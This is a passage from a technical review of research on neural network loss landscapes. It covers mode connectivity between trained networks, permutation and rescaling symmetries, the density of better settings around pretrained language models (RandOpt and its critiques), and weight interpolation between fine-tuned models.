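Tian and colleagues couldn't reliably connect independent networks with either Garipov and colleagues' curve training or AutoNEB. They trained a curve between two networks with different random seeds, both using an architecture called VGG16, and its loss was above 1.15 at its worst point. In four runs of AutoNEB with its standard settings, the highest loss on the path ranged from 0.52 to 1.65. The training script that Garipov and colleagues released has a default random seed, so anyone who runs it twice without changing the seed gets two networks with identical starting weights. Tian and colleagues did this with VGG16 and compared the two trained networks layer by layer. The cosine similarities, which are 1 for weights that point in the same direction and near 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.45 to 0.98. With different seeds they were close to zero. The released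 script is therefore easy to misuse, but these results don't show which seeds the 2018 experiments used.

Tian and colleagues propose moving one network towards the other in thousands of small steps, usually a few layers at a time. Each step shifts the chosen weights towards the destination, rescales them to keep their variance the same, trains the network briefly until its loss is low again, and rescales once more. Rescaling is needed because averaging unrelated sets of weights shrinks them. If each set has a squared norm of 100 and the two are at right angles, their midpoint has a squared norm of only 50. The order in which the layers are moved matters most. Moving every layer at once worked for a small network that classifies handwritten digits but failed for ResNet-18. Moving the layers in order from input to output worked best in general.

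On CIFAR-10, this method connected independently trained ResNet-18 networks by paths along which the training loss was at most about 0.04, and a more carefully tuned path stayed below 0.006. Tian and colleagues repeated the experiment at least ten times for ResNet-18 and two newer architectures and got nearly identical loss curves. One of the newer architectures was a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models. They also connected pairs of MobileNets, ShuffleNets, EfficientNets and RegNets. All of these networks classify images, so the results don't extend to language models.

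The comparison with AutoNEB is imperfect because Tian and colleagues ran AutoNEB on ResNet-20 and their own method on ResNet-18, which, despite the lower number, is much wider and has many times more parameters. Some of the theory suggests that wide networks are easier to connect. The new method also takes a lot of compute. Finding a path between two of the ResNet-18 networks took the equivalent of at least 3,584 passes through the data, while training one of them took 30.

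### Proofs for wide networks

The strongest theorem covers all solutions, not just those that training finds. According to Zhao and colleagues, Nguyen (2019) proved that the set of all settings with loss below any given threshold is connected if the first hidden layer has more than twice as many units as there are training examples. The theorem applies to networks with piecewise linear units, such as ReLUs, whose layers don't get wider after the first hidden layer. Nguyen later reduced the required width to one more than the number of examples. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so even the improved theorem requires a layer of 50,001 units. For a language model trained on a trillion tokens, the required width would be impractically large.

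A related group of theorems establishes a weaker property that is easy to confuse with connectedness. Sun and colleagues describe proofs that a deep network has no "spurious valleys" if its last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples and its units meet certain conditions. A spurious valley is a connected piece of the solution set, at some loss threshold, that contains no setting with the lowest possible loss. Without spurious valleys, a path leads from any setting to a best setting without rising above the starting loss, but the best settings may still lie in separate pieces. The two-weight network has no spurious valleys because each of its two branches contains perfect settings, but no low-loss path joins the branches.

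Kuditipudi and colleagues wanted a theorem for networks of realistic width, so they replaced the requirement on width with one on the solutions. They call a solution ε-dropout stable if one can keep at most half the units in the last hidden layer, rescale their outputs and silence the rest without raising the loss by more than ε. The same must hold for the last two hidden layers together, the last three, and so on back to the first. One suitable choice of units in each case is enough, and the network need not have been trained with dropout, which silences random units during training.

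Any two ε-dropout stable solutions of a ReLU network are connected by a path on which the loss is never more than ε above the loss at the worse end. The proof builds this path from two kinds of steps. The first moves the weights between the last hidden layer and the output along a straight line. The loss is convex in these weights, so it never exceeds the higher of its values at the two ends of the line. The second changes the incoming weights of a unit whose outgoing weights are zero, which doesn't affect the output.

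With one hidden layer, the path from network A to network B goes as follows:

1. Slide A's outgoing weights until only the useful half of its units contributes to the output. The loss rises by at most ε.
2. Give the idle units the incoming weights of the useful half of B.
3. Slide the outgoing weights so that A's half fades out as B's half takes over. By convexity, the loss stays at or below that of the worse half.
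4. Move B's units into their proper positions, using the units that are now idle as temporary storage.
5. Reverse the first step for B, bringing its other units back in.

Deeper networks need more of these moves, and the number of straight segments grows in proportion to the depth.

In the toy network with two hidden units, which outputs (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, the same moves replace the earlier rotation from a₁ = b₁ = 1 to a₁ = b₁ = −1 with straight segments:

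| Stage | a₁ | b₁ | a₂ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Give the idle second unit an incoming weight | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shift the work to the second unit | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Reverse the first unit's incoming weight | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Shift the work back | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Clear the second unit | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The output is exactly x in every row and at every point on the straight lines between rows.

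Kuditipudi and colleagues also prove a version for noise-stable networks, in which random disturbances to one layer have little effect on later layers. A path between two such networks needs only ten straight segments, however deep the networks are. The bound on the extra loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the width of the narrowest hidden layer, so making the network four times wider halves the bound if the other quantities stay the same. If a much narrower network can also do the task, the path can go through that network, and far fewer than half of the units need to be idle.

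Experiments by Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that some trained networks come close to meeting these conditions. Small convolutional networks with 32 filters per layer, trained on handwritten digits without dropout, were fairly stable when the researchers removed filters at random and kept the best of 20 attempts. VGG-11 networks trained without dropout were also fairly stable, except in the first few layers. The two VGG-11 networks that a straight line failed to connect had been trained with dropout. The path between them, built from the theory without a search, kept training loss fairly low and accuracy high. All these networks are much narrower than Nguyen's theorem requires.

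But extra width alone doesn't connect every solution. For any number h of hidden units, Kuditipudi and colleagues construct a dataset on which a network with one hidden layer has two perfect settings that no path of perfect settings connects. A network with just two hidden units produced the labels, so a large h leaves plenty of spare width. One perfect setting uses two units, one of which has a negative outgoing weight, and the other uses all h units, all with positive outgoing weights. On any path from the second setting to the first, some outgoing weight must reach zero while none of the others is negative. They prove that no such setting can fit the data. This is consistent with Nguyen's theorem because the dataset has more than three times as many examples as the network has hidden units.

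Symmetries also help explain why solutions connect or stay apart. Zhao and colleagues, for example, added a skip connection to a three-layer network with one weight per layer. Suppose this network outputs w₃(w₂w₁ + 1)x and must return x. When w₁ is zero, the skip connection still carries the input to the last layer, so the network returns x exactly if w₃ = 1, whatever the value of w₂. The first weight can therefore pass through zero and change sign, which joins two of the four original pieces of the solution set. In this network and in the one with two hidden units, a weight can change sign because another part of the network can temporarily replace its contribution.

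### Straight lines and the order of units

Straight lines fail mainly because two networks can learn the same thing but order their units differently. Suppose two networks both compute the absolute value of x by adding two ReLU units, one that responds to positive inputs and one that responds to negative inputs. The incoming weights are 1 and −1 in the first network, and −1 and 1 in the second. Halfway along the straight line between the networks, both incoming weights are zero, so the output is zero for every input. If we swap the second network's units, the two networks become identical and there is no barrier between them.

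Independently trained networks may learn similar units in different orders, in which case averaging their weights mixes units that do unrelated jobs. According to Zhao and colleagues, Entezari and colleagues (2022) conjectured that this fully explains the loss barriers between solutions. If so, loss stays low along the straight line between any two solutions that SGD finds, once the units of one network are reordered to match the other's. Ainsworth and colleagues (2023) developed algorithms that search for this order. One chooses the order that brings the two sets of weights as close together as possible, and another matches units that respond similarly to the same inputs. Jordan and colleagues later lowered the barriers further by rescaling the signals inside the interpolated networks.

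Zhao and colleagues prove a weaker form of the conjecture for the linear networks whose separate pieces they counted. With at least two units per layer, reordering the units can bring any perfect setting into the same connected piece as any other, though the path between them may still have to curve. In a two-layer network, the two pieces contain weight matrices with positive and negative determinants, and swapping two units changes the sign.

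Rescaling is another symmetry that, like reordering, can put a barrier on the straight line between two good settings. The settings (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) of the two-weight network differ only in scale, and the barrier grows as the difference in scale grows. Between (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), it is about 600. Zhao and colleagues give other examples in which the barrier between perfect settings has no upper limit.

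With more than two networks, pairwise alignments may be inconsistent. Reordering A's units to match B's, then B's to match C's, then C's to match A's may not restore the original order. *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) presents an algorithm that prevents this by aligning all the networks to a shared ordering, so none has to serve as the reference. The aim is to average the networks' weights into one working network, which requires low loss between them.

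Transformers have symmetries beyond reordering their units. An attention layer computes how strongly one token draws on another by multiplying one token's vector by a matrix Q and the other's by a matrix K, then taking the dot product of the results. If we multiply Q by any invertible matrix M and K by the inverse of M's transpose, all the dot products stay the same. Two transformers can therefore compute the same thing even when no reordering of their units would make their Q and K matrices match. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extends alignment to these wider symmetries and reports straight paths with little or no barrier between independently trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 language models.

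### How early two runs separate

Error often stays low along the straight line between two networks, without any alignment, if they share the first part of their training. Frankle and colleagues (2020) trained a network for a while, made two copies, and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. Error rose along the line between the finished copies if the network was copied very early, but stayed low if it was copied after the first few passes through the data. For a small network trained on handwritten digits, error often stayed low along the line even between independent runs.

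Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the randomness from this experiment. They copied a partly trained network, changed one copy slightly, and then trained both on exactly the same data in the same order. Any later difference between the copies must come from that one change. They measured the barrier between the finished networks θ and θ′ as the maximum, over all α between 0 and 1, of

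ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)

where ℓ is the training loss. Subtracting the last two terms ensures that a simple difference in loss between the two ends doesn't count as a barrier.

Kwok and colleagues found that, for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to produce a barrier between the resulting network and one trained without the change. The same small changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. By the halfway point, only very large changes, about 10% of the scale of the initial weights, left any barrier. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in the learning rate at the start of training both made the result less sensitive, but even together they didn't remove the barriers caused by changing the initial weights.

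Reordering the units didn't lower these barriers at all. Kwok and colleagues used an approximate alignment method, so a better order might exist, but they consider this unlikely because the same method reduces barriers between networks with different starting weights. They also found that the networks' internal representations differed more when the barrier was higher. The two copies seem to have learned different functions, rather than the same function with the units in a different order.

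Garipov and colleagues' script doesn't fix all the randomness, so two runs with the same seed train on slightly different versions of the images. If VGG16 behaves like ResNet-20, these differences may be enough to create a barrier between the two trained networks. Connecting such networks is easier than connecting independent ones, but not necessarily trivial.

Fine-tuning, which trains an already trained network on a new task, is generally much less sensitive to small changes than training from random weights, but more training beforehand doesn't always reduce that sensitivity. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned versions of the language model BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of its original training. On two of the language tasks, the version with the most training had the largest barriers. They speculate that long training may make a model brittle.

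### What a connecting path leaves open

The experiments concern solutions that training finds, and Tian and colleagues suggest that all of these may lie in one connected low-loss region. They found paths even between networks trained poorly, with a constantly high learning rate and no penalty on large weights. They acknowledge that no theory establishes the general claim, and all their networks came from gradient-based training. Solutions that training doesn't find may be disconnected from the rest, like the ones Kuditipudi and colleagues constructed or most solutions of the binary perceptron.

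A path may also be much harder to find than to describe. Tian and colleagues' method trains the network back to low loss at every step. They checked that the loss stays low on the short straight lines between consecutive points, so the path is continuous. This doesn't establish how wide the path is, or whether the loss would stay low after small steps in other directions.

Networks along a path differ in behaviour. Wilson (2025), one of Garipov's co-authors, writes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that the settings along such curves make different predictions on test data, so they are not just symmetric copies of one another. On the ResNet-18 path of Tian and colleagues, the test loss rose while the training loss stayed low. Both results suggest that a network can change what it does on new inputs while its training loss stays low, but neither shows that it can become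 simpler.

One measure of simplicity, the size of the weights, can change along a path. Tian and colleagues also moved single networks towards the origin, shrinking their weights while keeping the training loss low. This worked for networks with normalization layers, which rescale signals and so cancel most of the effect of shrinking the weights. In a small network without such layers, accuracy dropped markedly. Much of the apparent gain in simplicity therefore comes from a symmetry, as it did when the toy network moved from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1).

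Speed varies even less, because every network on one of these paths has the same architecture. The paths that Kuditipudi and colleagues construct pass through networks that use only half their units, and those networks could run faster if someone removed the idle half. But their theorem assumes that an accurate half-sized network exists, and they construct the path from it. Finding a path by another method wouldn't show that such a network exists.

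All these methods also require both ends of the path in advance, so using one to turn a slow network into a fast one would mean training the fast network first.

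## How common are better settings around a pretrained model?

If good settings were dense enough, one could find a better network by adding random noise to the weights of an existing one. Gan and Isola tried this on instruction-tuned versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models, with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion parameters. They added independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 to every weight and scored the results on several tasks. These included GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target.

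Around the smallest model, about 0% of 500 perturbed models matched or beat the original on GSM8K, and 8% did on Countdown. Around the largest, 64% did on GSM8K and 60% on Countdown. The share also rose with model size when Gan and Isola counted only perturbed models that improved on the original by at least 5%. They call the neighbourhood of a large model a "thicket" of good solutions.

The noise changes each weight only slightly, but the total change is large. Noise of size σ on n weights has a typical length of σ√n. For σ = 0.005, that is about 110 for the model with 0.5 billion weights, 420 for one with 7 billion and 900 for the one with 32 billion. So the largest model usually kept its accuracy after a change about eight times as long as the one that damaged the smallest.

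### What an ordinary slope would produce

Some density is to be expected around any network that isn't already at its best. The following null model is an illustration of how much. Suppose a task's score changes linearly near the trained weights, and let g be its gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each weight. Random noise then changes the score by a Gaussian amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ|g|, where |g| is the length of the gradient. The solution density at margin m is

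δ(m) = P(Z ≥ m / (σ|g|))

where Z is a standard Gaussian variable.

| Margin m, in units of σ\|g\| | Solution density |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.13% |

The first row is the same for every slope, so only a positive margin is informative. Even then, the density may only reflect how steep the slope is. If σ|g| is 2.5 percentage points, 2.3% of perturbations improve the score by at least 5 points. If the slope is twice as steep, 16% do. Density could therefore rise with model size because larger models sit on steeper slopes for these tasks, even if there are no separate expert models nearby.

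Random noise is also a very inefficient way to raise the score. Its component along any one direction, including the gradient, is typically only σ. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random change of length 420 moves the score about as much as a step of length 0.005 along the gradient. In the null model, the rest of the noise has no effect on the score.

The null model doesn't fit the measurements for the smallest or largest models. Around the smallest model, nearly all the noise lowered the score, so the score's curvature must have mattered more than its slope. Around the largest, the density at zero margin was above 50%, which a slope alone can't produce. Ties may explain part of the excess, because the density at zero margin includes perturbed models that only equal the original. Accuracy on a fixed set of questions changes in jumps, so if a model always picks its top-scoring token,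 small enough noise changes no answers and gives a density of 100%. The null model suits a smooth score better, such as the average probability of answering correctly.

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) tested a linear approximation on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. A language model scores every possible next token at each step. With noise of 0.001 per weight, the approximation reproduced 90% of the changes in the top-scoring token. This fell to 47% with noise of 0.004 and 25% with noise of 0.006. The null model is therefore a reasonable guide at noise of 0.001 but a poor one at 0.005, the level at which Gan and Isola measured density.

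### Specialists

Gan and Isola tested whether the same perturbations help on every task by scoring 500 of them on seven tasks: four kinds of maths problem, programming, putting the sentences of a story in order, and classifying chemical reactions. They ranked the perturbations on each task and averaged the correlations between the rankings. Their measure of diversity, spectral discordance, is one minus this average. It is 0 if every task ranks the perturbations identically and 1 if the correlations average zero, and with seven tasks it can't exceed 7/6.

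Perturbations that help one task tend to hurt others, and this discordance rose with model size. Gan and Isola therefore conclude that the neighbouring models are specialists and that the original model is a compromise between many tasks.

The null model also produces specialists. Under this model, the correlation between the changes in two tasks' scores is the cosine of the angle between their gradients. If all seven gradients are at right angles to each other, discordance is 1, and only one random step in 128 improves all seven tasks. Small models could have lower discordance simply because noise damages them, lowering all their scores together.

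The same geometry applies to trading accuracy for simplicity, if simplicity has a smooth measure such as the squared norm of the weights. Let φ be the angle between the direction that raises accuracy fastest and the direction that lowers this measure fastest. A very small random step improves both accuracy and simplicity with probability (180° − φ)/360°. This is 25% when the directions are at right angles and zero when they are opposite, as they are on a smooth Pareto front like the two-weight network's.

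Gaussian noise almost never sets a weight to exactly zero, so it can't reduce the number of multiplications. A perturbed language model might still finish sooner by writing shorter answers.

### Guessing and voting

Gan and Isola turned random perturbation into a training method called RandOpt. In its main form, it works as follows:

1. Make 5,000 perturbed copies of the model, with noise of 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003 per weight.
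2. Score each copy on 200 training examples.
3. Keep the 50 best.
4. Give every new question to all 50 and return their most common answer.

The method uses no gradients or sequential updates. With equal training compute, it matched or beat the reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO in most comparisons, though answering a question takes 50 times as much computation. On Countdown, it raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 10.8% to 63.6%.

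Most of this gain disappears without the vote. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026) compared the best single perturbation with the vote across 25 combinations of model and task. Average accuracy was 41.9% for the original models, 43.5% for the best single perturbation and 56.3% for the vote of 50. For Llama on Countdown, the best single perturbation scored 10.7%, no better than the original. The figures for the original models and the vote match Gan and Isola's, so they aren't an independent replication.

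Reported accuracies for single guesses differ. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues report 59.1%, barely above the original model's 58.8%. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) quotes 67.9% from Gan and Isola. In that paper's preliminary runs on models with up to 3 billion parameters, the best of 1,000 guesses changed test accuracy by −1.2 to +6.5 points.

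Luck in the selection step makes single guesses look better than they are. Suppose a perturbation changes whether 40 of the 200 selection answers are correct, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. The best of 5,000 such perturbations would then score about 11 points higher than the original by chance.

Cendra and colleagues observed this effect on GSM8K in a search that used earlier scores to choose later guesses. Among the top candidates, accuracy on the 200 selection questions rose from about 80% to 88%, while accuracy on test questions stayed at about 68%. *Self-WSP* (2026) tried 352 random edits to one model. To guard against such luck, it compared the edits with the variation in accuracy when nothing changes, then retested the best ones on new questions and found that a few helped.

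Voting among perturbed models can raise accuracy even when none of them is better than the original. If each of 50 models has a 40% chance of answering a question correctly and the wrong answers are spread over many alternatives, the correct answer will usually get the most votes.

RandOpt's success is therefore a poor measure of solution density. *Modular Norm RandOpt* (Yoshihara and Hamade, 2026) scaled the noise to suit each part of the network. On GSM8K, a vote among 25 guesses made with this noise beat a vote among 300 ordinary guesses, a reduction of at least twelvefold in the number of guesses needed. The higher density of good guesses accounted for a reduction of only 1.2 to 1.8 times. Most of the improvement in accuracy was associated with a better spread of correct votes across questions.

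### Gains without changing the weights

Dufour and colleagues reran Gan and Isola's code on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and reproduced the gains. Final accuracy was within 3.7 points of the published figure on six tasks and 6.8 points higher on Countdown. They also found that adding noise to just one of the model's stacked blocks produced much of the improvement on Countdown.

Next, they left all the weights alone and added a fixed random number to each token's logit. This made some tokens slightly but consistently more likely in each copy of the model, and others less likely. With the same selection and voting, this raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 63.3% to 81.3%. Adding noise to all the weights instead raised it to 74.7% with the same number of guesses. In a larger comparison, with 5,000 guesses for each of 28 combinations of model and task, the two methods were statistically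 indistinguishable in 22 combinations, and each was significantly better in three of the remaining six.

An even simpler method, sampling many answers from the original model and taking a vote, scored 92.1% on Countdown, compared with 91.7% for RandOpt. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for voting with the same model, and this low score was part of their case that perturbing the weights helped. Selection still mattered with weaker models. On Countdown with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, voting alone peaked at 34.3%, while RandOpt reached 37.4%.

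Dufour and colleagues also looked for better parameter settings near those of an image model with 6.7 billion parameters. Adding noise to its weights improved accuracy by at most one point, even when they refitted the final classifier to each perturbed model. Adding random biases to the outputs improved accuracy by 5 to 6 points on two datasets whose test images differed systematically from the training images.

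These results remove most of the support that RandOpt's ensembles gave to the thicket picture. They don't contradict the density measurements, which come from testing one perturbed model at a time, and Dufour and colleagues accept that the neighbourhood may still contain useful structure. But if random changes to token preferences work as well as random changes to weights, many of the "experts" may be the original model with slightly different token preferences.

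Gan and Isola found some evidence of this themselves. They broke down RandOpt's results on GSM8K for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, where an ensemble of 50 voting models answered 86.7% of questions correctly. On 19.0% of the questions, the original model had found the right answer but written it in a format that the marking program rejected. On another 12.3%, the original's answer was wrong and the ensemble corrected it. The ensemble got 0.7% of the questions wrong that the original had got right.

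These figures imply that the original model scored only about 56%, but the same model scores 79.8% in Gan and Isola's main results. The split between format and reasoning seems to depend heavily on how strictly one marks the answers. Because the split describes the ensemble, the 12.3% doesn't show that any single neighbour reasons better than the original.

### Reaching better settings in steps

Much better single models exist, and methods that take many small steps find them more reliably than a single random guess. Gan and Isola describe how Qiu and colleagues (2025) trained language models with evolution strategies. These methods also score random perturbations, but then move the weights towards the ones that scored well and repeat from the new position. In Gan and Isola's comparison, 167 steps with 30 perturbations each, about 5,000 trials, produced a single Llama model that scored 60.3%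 on Countdown.

Yoshihara and Hamade found a similar gap with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. With 3,000 trials, evolution strategies scored 35.7% on Countdown, while the best single guess scored 16.2%, even with Yoshihara and Hamade's improved noise. The original model scored 12.4%.

The null model shows why repeating small steps works so much better than a single round of guesses. The best of 5,000 guesses typically improves the score by about 3.7 times σ|g|. The chance that one guess improves it by twice as much is about one in ten trillion, but a second round of 5,000 guesses, starting from the best of the first, typically reaches that total if the slope stays the same. Settings that are extremely rare among random guesses can therefore be easy to reach gradually. Sliding through the solution set requires a useful small step from each new position, and a single measurement of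 density around the starting point can't show whether those steps exist.

Zhang and colleagues also merged 500 perturbations into one update, giving more weight to those that scored well and pointed in compatible directions, and sometimes repeated the process from the updated model. This raised average accuracy from 41.9% to 50.0% without a vote. To check whether successful perturbations had anything in common, they repeatedly split the best ones into two halves. The halves shared a small set of directions in all 25 combinations of model and task, but their average directions agreed reliably in only ten.

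Other research also suggests that relatively few directions matter when adapting a pretrained model. According to Gan and Isola, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that a small number of directions dominate the improvements from fine-tuning, and Morris and colleagues (2026) taught a model mathematical reasoning by training only 13 parameters. Cendra and colleagues report that this model, a version of Qwen2.5, reached 91% on GSM8K.

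Better settings can be rare even when few directions matter. Suppose an improvement required the weights to move by more than σ the right way along each of 13 independent directions, and movement in any other direction made no difference. Only about four random settings in 100 billion would qualify, compared with 16% if a single direction mattered.

The free directions help explain why noise of this length can be harmless. Wang and colleagues argue that good weights lie on a thin, structured surface, so any method that generates weights must capture strong correlations between them. Gan and Isola's noise has no correlations, yet on two tasks it usually preserved or improved the largest model's accuracy. Good settings must therefore extend far in most directions, at least near that model. That region may still be unusual, like the rare dense clusters of solutions that simple algorithms reach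 in binary perceptrons.

### When thickets form

Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts how a one-dimensional signal will continue. They trained it on a mixture of straight lines, sine waves, square waves and other shapes, then made 1,000 copies and added noise of 0.002 to the weights of each. The perturbed copies continued a given signal in many ways, mostly with shapes like those in the training data. When the test signal was a straight line, some copies continued it much better than the original network did.

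In the same test on an untrained network, small noise hardly changed the predictions, and larger noise changed them without producing good ones. A network trained only on straight lines already continued them almost perfectly, so no perturbation could improve it much, just as none can improve the two-weight network at (1, 1).

In this experiment, better neighbours appeared when the network had trained on several kinds of signal and could not determine which kind it was given. Language models also train on highly varied data, but Gan and Isola leave open whether this variety creates their thickets. If it does, a high density reflects how much a model compromises between tasks. A network trained thoroughly on one objective might have few better neighbours, even if its solution set is large.

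### Beyond 32 billion parameters

The density measurements cover models with up to 32 billion parameters, and the trend with size comes only from the Qwen2.5 family. Gan and Isola ran RandOpt only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Dufour and colleagues tested language models with up to 7 billion parameters, and they note that larger models may have effects in weight space that noise in the logits can't imitate.

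Density can't keep rising on a fixed test, because as a model approaches a perfect score, its neighbours have less room to beat it by a given margin. Gan and Isola saw a related pattern in RandOpt's gains on Countdown, which grew rapidly once models reached about 1.5 billion parameters and then shrank as the original models improved. Measuring density around today's strongest models would require tasks they still often fail.

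The choice of noise also affects the trend. Gan and Isola used the same σ for every model size, so they searched much further from the larger models in total distance. To match the smallest model's total distance, the 32-billion-parameter model would need noise of about 0.0006 per weight. The null model should be more accurate with such small noise. If the density at a positive margin still rose with model size when total distance was fixed, that would suggest steeper slopes around larger models.

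## Can a model be moved between two objectives by moving its weights?

The most direct way to slide from one trained network to another is to average their weights in changing proportions. If a network with weights w₁ does well on one objective and a network with weights w₂ does well on another, the interpolated network has weights

w(t) = (1 − t)w₁ + t·w₂

and t runs from 0 to 1. This is the same straight line along which independently trained networks usually fail. It works much better between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. What the networks on the line trade is performance on different tasks, rewards or kinds of data, not speed.

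### Why a shared start helps

Suppose two networks are fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights. If the changes are small enough, a network's output is close to linear in its weights, so averaging the two networks' weights gives roughly the same result as averaging their predictions in the same proportions. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) points out that the two methods are identical when fine-tuning changes only the last layer. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) found that averaging predictions worked somewhat better than averaging weights in an image-captioning test, but averaging predictions requires running both networks.

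The two-weight network from earlier, which outputs abx, shows how much the starting weights can matter. Suppose one task is to return x and another is to return 4x, with losses (ab − 1)² and (ab − 4)². Any product ab between 1 and 4 is Pareto optimal, because any change that helps one task hurts the other. On the line from (1, 1) to (2, 2), the product rises from 1 to 4, so every network on that line is Pareto optimal. The weights (−2, −2) also return 4x, but the midpoint between them and (1, 1) is (−0.5, −0.5), where the product is 0.25. The losses there are 0.56 and 14.06, both worse than the losses of 0 and 9 at (1, 1).

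Averaging is also useful with a single objective. A "model soup" is an average, usually in equal parts, of several networks fine-tuned on the same objective with different training settings. Rame and colleagues explain that its purpose is to even out the variation between runs.

### Accuracy against robustness

Wortsman and colleagues studied CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. It can classify an image without further training by choosing the best-matching caption, such as "a photo of a lemon". Used this way, it correctly labelled 76.2% of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. It averaged 73.3% on five related test sets that included sketches, sculptures and images chosen because another network had misclassified them. Training a new last layer on ImageNet raised accuracy on ImageNet to 85.4% but lowered the average on the five related sets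 to 71.8%.

WiSE-FT interpolates between a network's original weights and its fine-tuned ones. When ImageNet accuracy is plotted against accuracy on the shifted test sets, the interpolated networks form a curve that bows outwards, beyond the straight line between the two ends. With every layer fine-tuned, WiSE-FT beat earlier methods by 4 to 6 percentage points on the shifted sets and raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. The midpoint, t = 0.5, was close to the best choice in most experiments. On six further shifted test sets, which included satellite images and video frames, the midpoint beat the fine-tuned network by between 1.7 and 23.2 points, and it lost at most 0.3 points on images like those used for fine-tuning.

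Where an interpolated network beats the fine-tuned one on both accuracy and robustness, the fine-tuned network was not on the Pareto front, and moving from it along the first part of that curve involves no tradeoff. Moving further along the curve trades accuracy for robustness.

*Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) applies the technique to a robot controller. It multiplies a small trained change in the weights by factors from 0 to 1 and tracks how the robot's success rate varies as its style of movement shifts.

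### Two hypotheses about the line

Rame and colleagues applied interpolation to competing rewards. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a language model already trained to follow instructions, in two separate reinforcement learning runs. In the summarization experiments, one run rewarded completeness and the other factual accuracy. They then interpolated between the two resulting sets of weights and proposed two working hypotheses about the line between them.

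According to the first, each reward R at a point on the line is at least as high as the corresponding mixture of its values at the two ends:

R(w(t)) ≥ (1 − t)R(w₁) + t·R(w₂)

This rules out a dip in the middle. The second, much stronger hypothesis is that the networks on the line form the Pareto front for all networks that the same kind of fine-tuning can reach.

Nobody knows the true front for a language model, so Rame and colleagues approximated it by training separate networks on weighted sums of the two rewards, (1 − μ)R₁ + μR₂, for several values of μ. They compared the front these networks formed with the interpolated one by measuring the area between each front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. For news summaries, the area was 0.367 with interpolation and 0.340 with separate training. For summaries of Reddit posts, interpolation was slightly better, at 1.176 against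 1.186. In image captioning, both scored 0.140. A separately trained network did slightly better at making a simulated humanoid walk both fast and cautiously, and interpolation did better at generating images for two aesthetic rewards.

Interpolation worked better when the two rewards were more alike. In captioning, separate training did better than interpolation when one of the rewards was METEOR, and fine-tuning on METEOR had made the other scores worse. Interpolated image generators also did worse when Rame and colleagues added a reward inversely related to image quality. They accept that the method is likely to do less well when rewards are fully opposed.

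### A smooth line that misses the front

Two quadratic losses are enough to separate the hypotheses. Let

L₁ = ½(x² + 10y²)

L₂ = ½(10(x − 1)² + (y − 1)²)

The first loss has its minimum at (0, 0) and curves ten times as steeply in y as in x. The second has its minimum at (1, 1) and curves more steeply in x than in y. Each loss is 5.5 at the other's minimum.

With equal weight on both losses, the best point is where their gradients cancel. That gives x + 10(x − 1) = 0 and 10y + (y − 1) = 0, so the point is (10/11, 1/11), and each loss there is about 0.45. At the midpoint of the straight line, (½, ½), each loss is 1.375, about three times as high. The midpoint is worse because L₁ is more sensitive to y, which should stay near 0, and L₂ is more sensitive to x, which should stay near 1.

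| Weight μ on L₂ | Pareto point | Weighted loss there | Lowest weighted loss on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.53, 0.01) | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | (0.77, 0.03) | 0.41 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | (0.91, 0.09) | 0.45 | 1.38 |
| 0.75 | (0.97, 0.23) | 0.41 | 1.03 |
| 0.9 | (0.99, 0.47) | 0.29 | 0.50 |

The first hypothesis holds here by a wide margin. Averaging the losses at the two endpoints gives 2.75, and the actual loss at the midpoint is half that. A plot of only the interpolated networks would show a smooth, well-shaped tradeoff curve with no barrier, but it would not show that far better compromises existed nearby.

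It isn't hard to work out when the line does follow the front. Write H₁ and H₂ for the matrices of curvatures, and d for w₂ − w₁. At the Pareto point for weight μ, the gradients cancel:

(1 − μ)H₁(w − w₁) + μH₂(w − w₂) = 0

Substituting a point on the line, w = w₁ + td, gives

(1 − μ)t·H₁d = μ(1 − t)·H₂d

So the line coincides with the Pareto path exactly when H₁d and H₂d point in the same direction. In the example they are (1, 10) and (10, 1), which are far from parallel. They would be parallel if one curvature matrix were a multiple of the other. Rame and colleagues prove the special case in which each reward curves equally in every direction. They would also be parallel if the minima were at (0, 0) and (1, 0), even with the curvatures unchanged, because the minima would then differ only in x.

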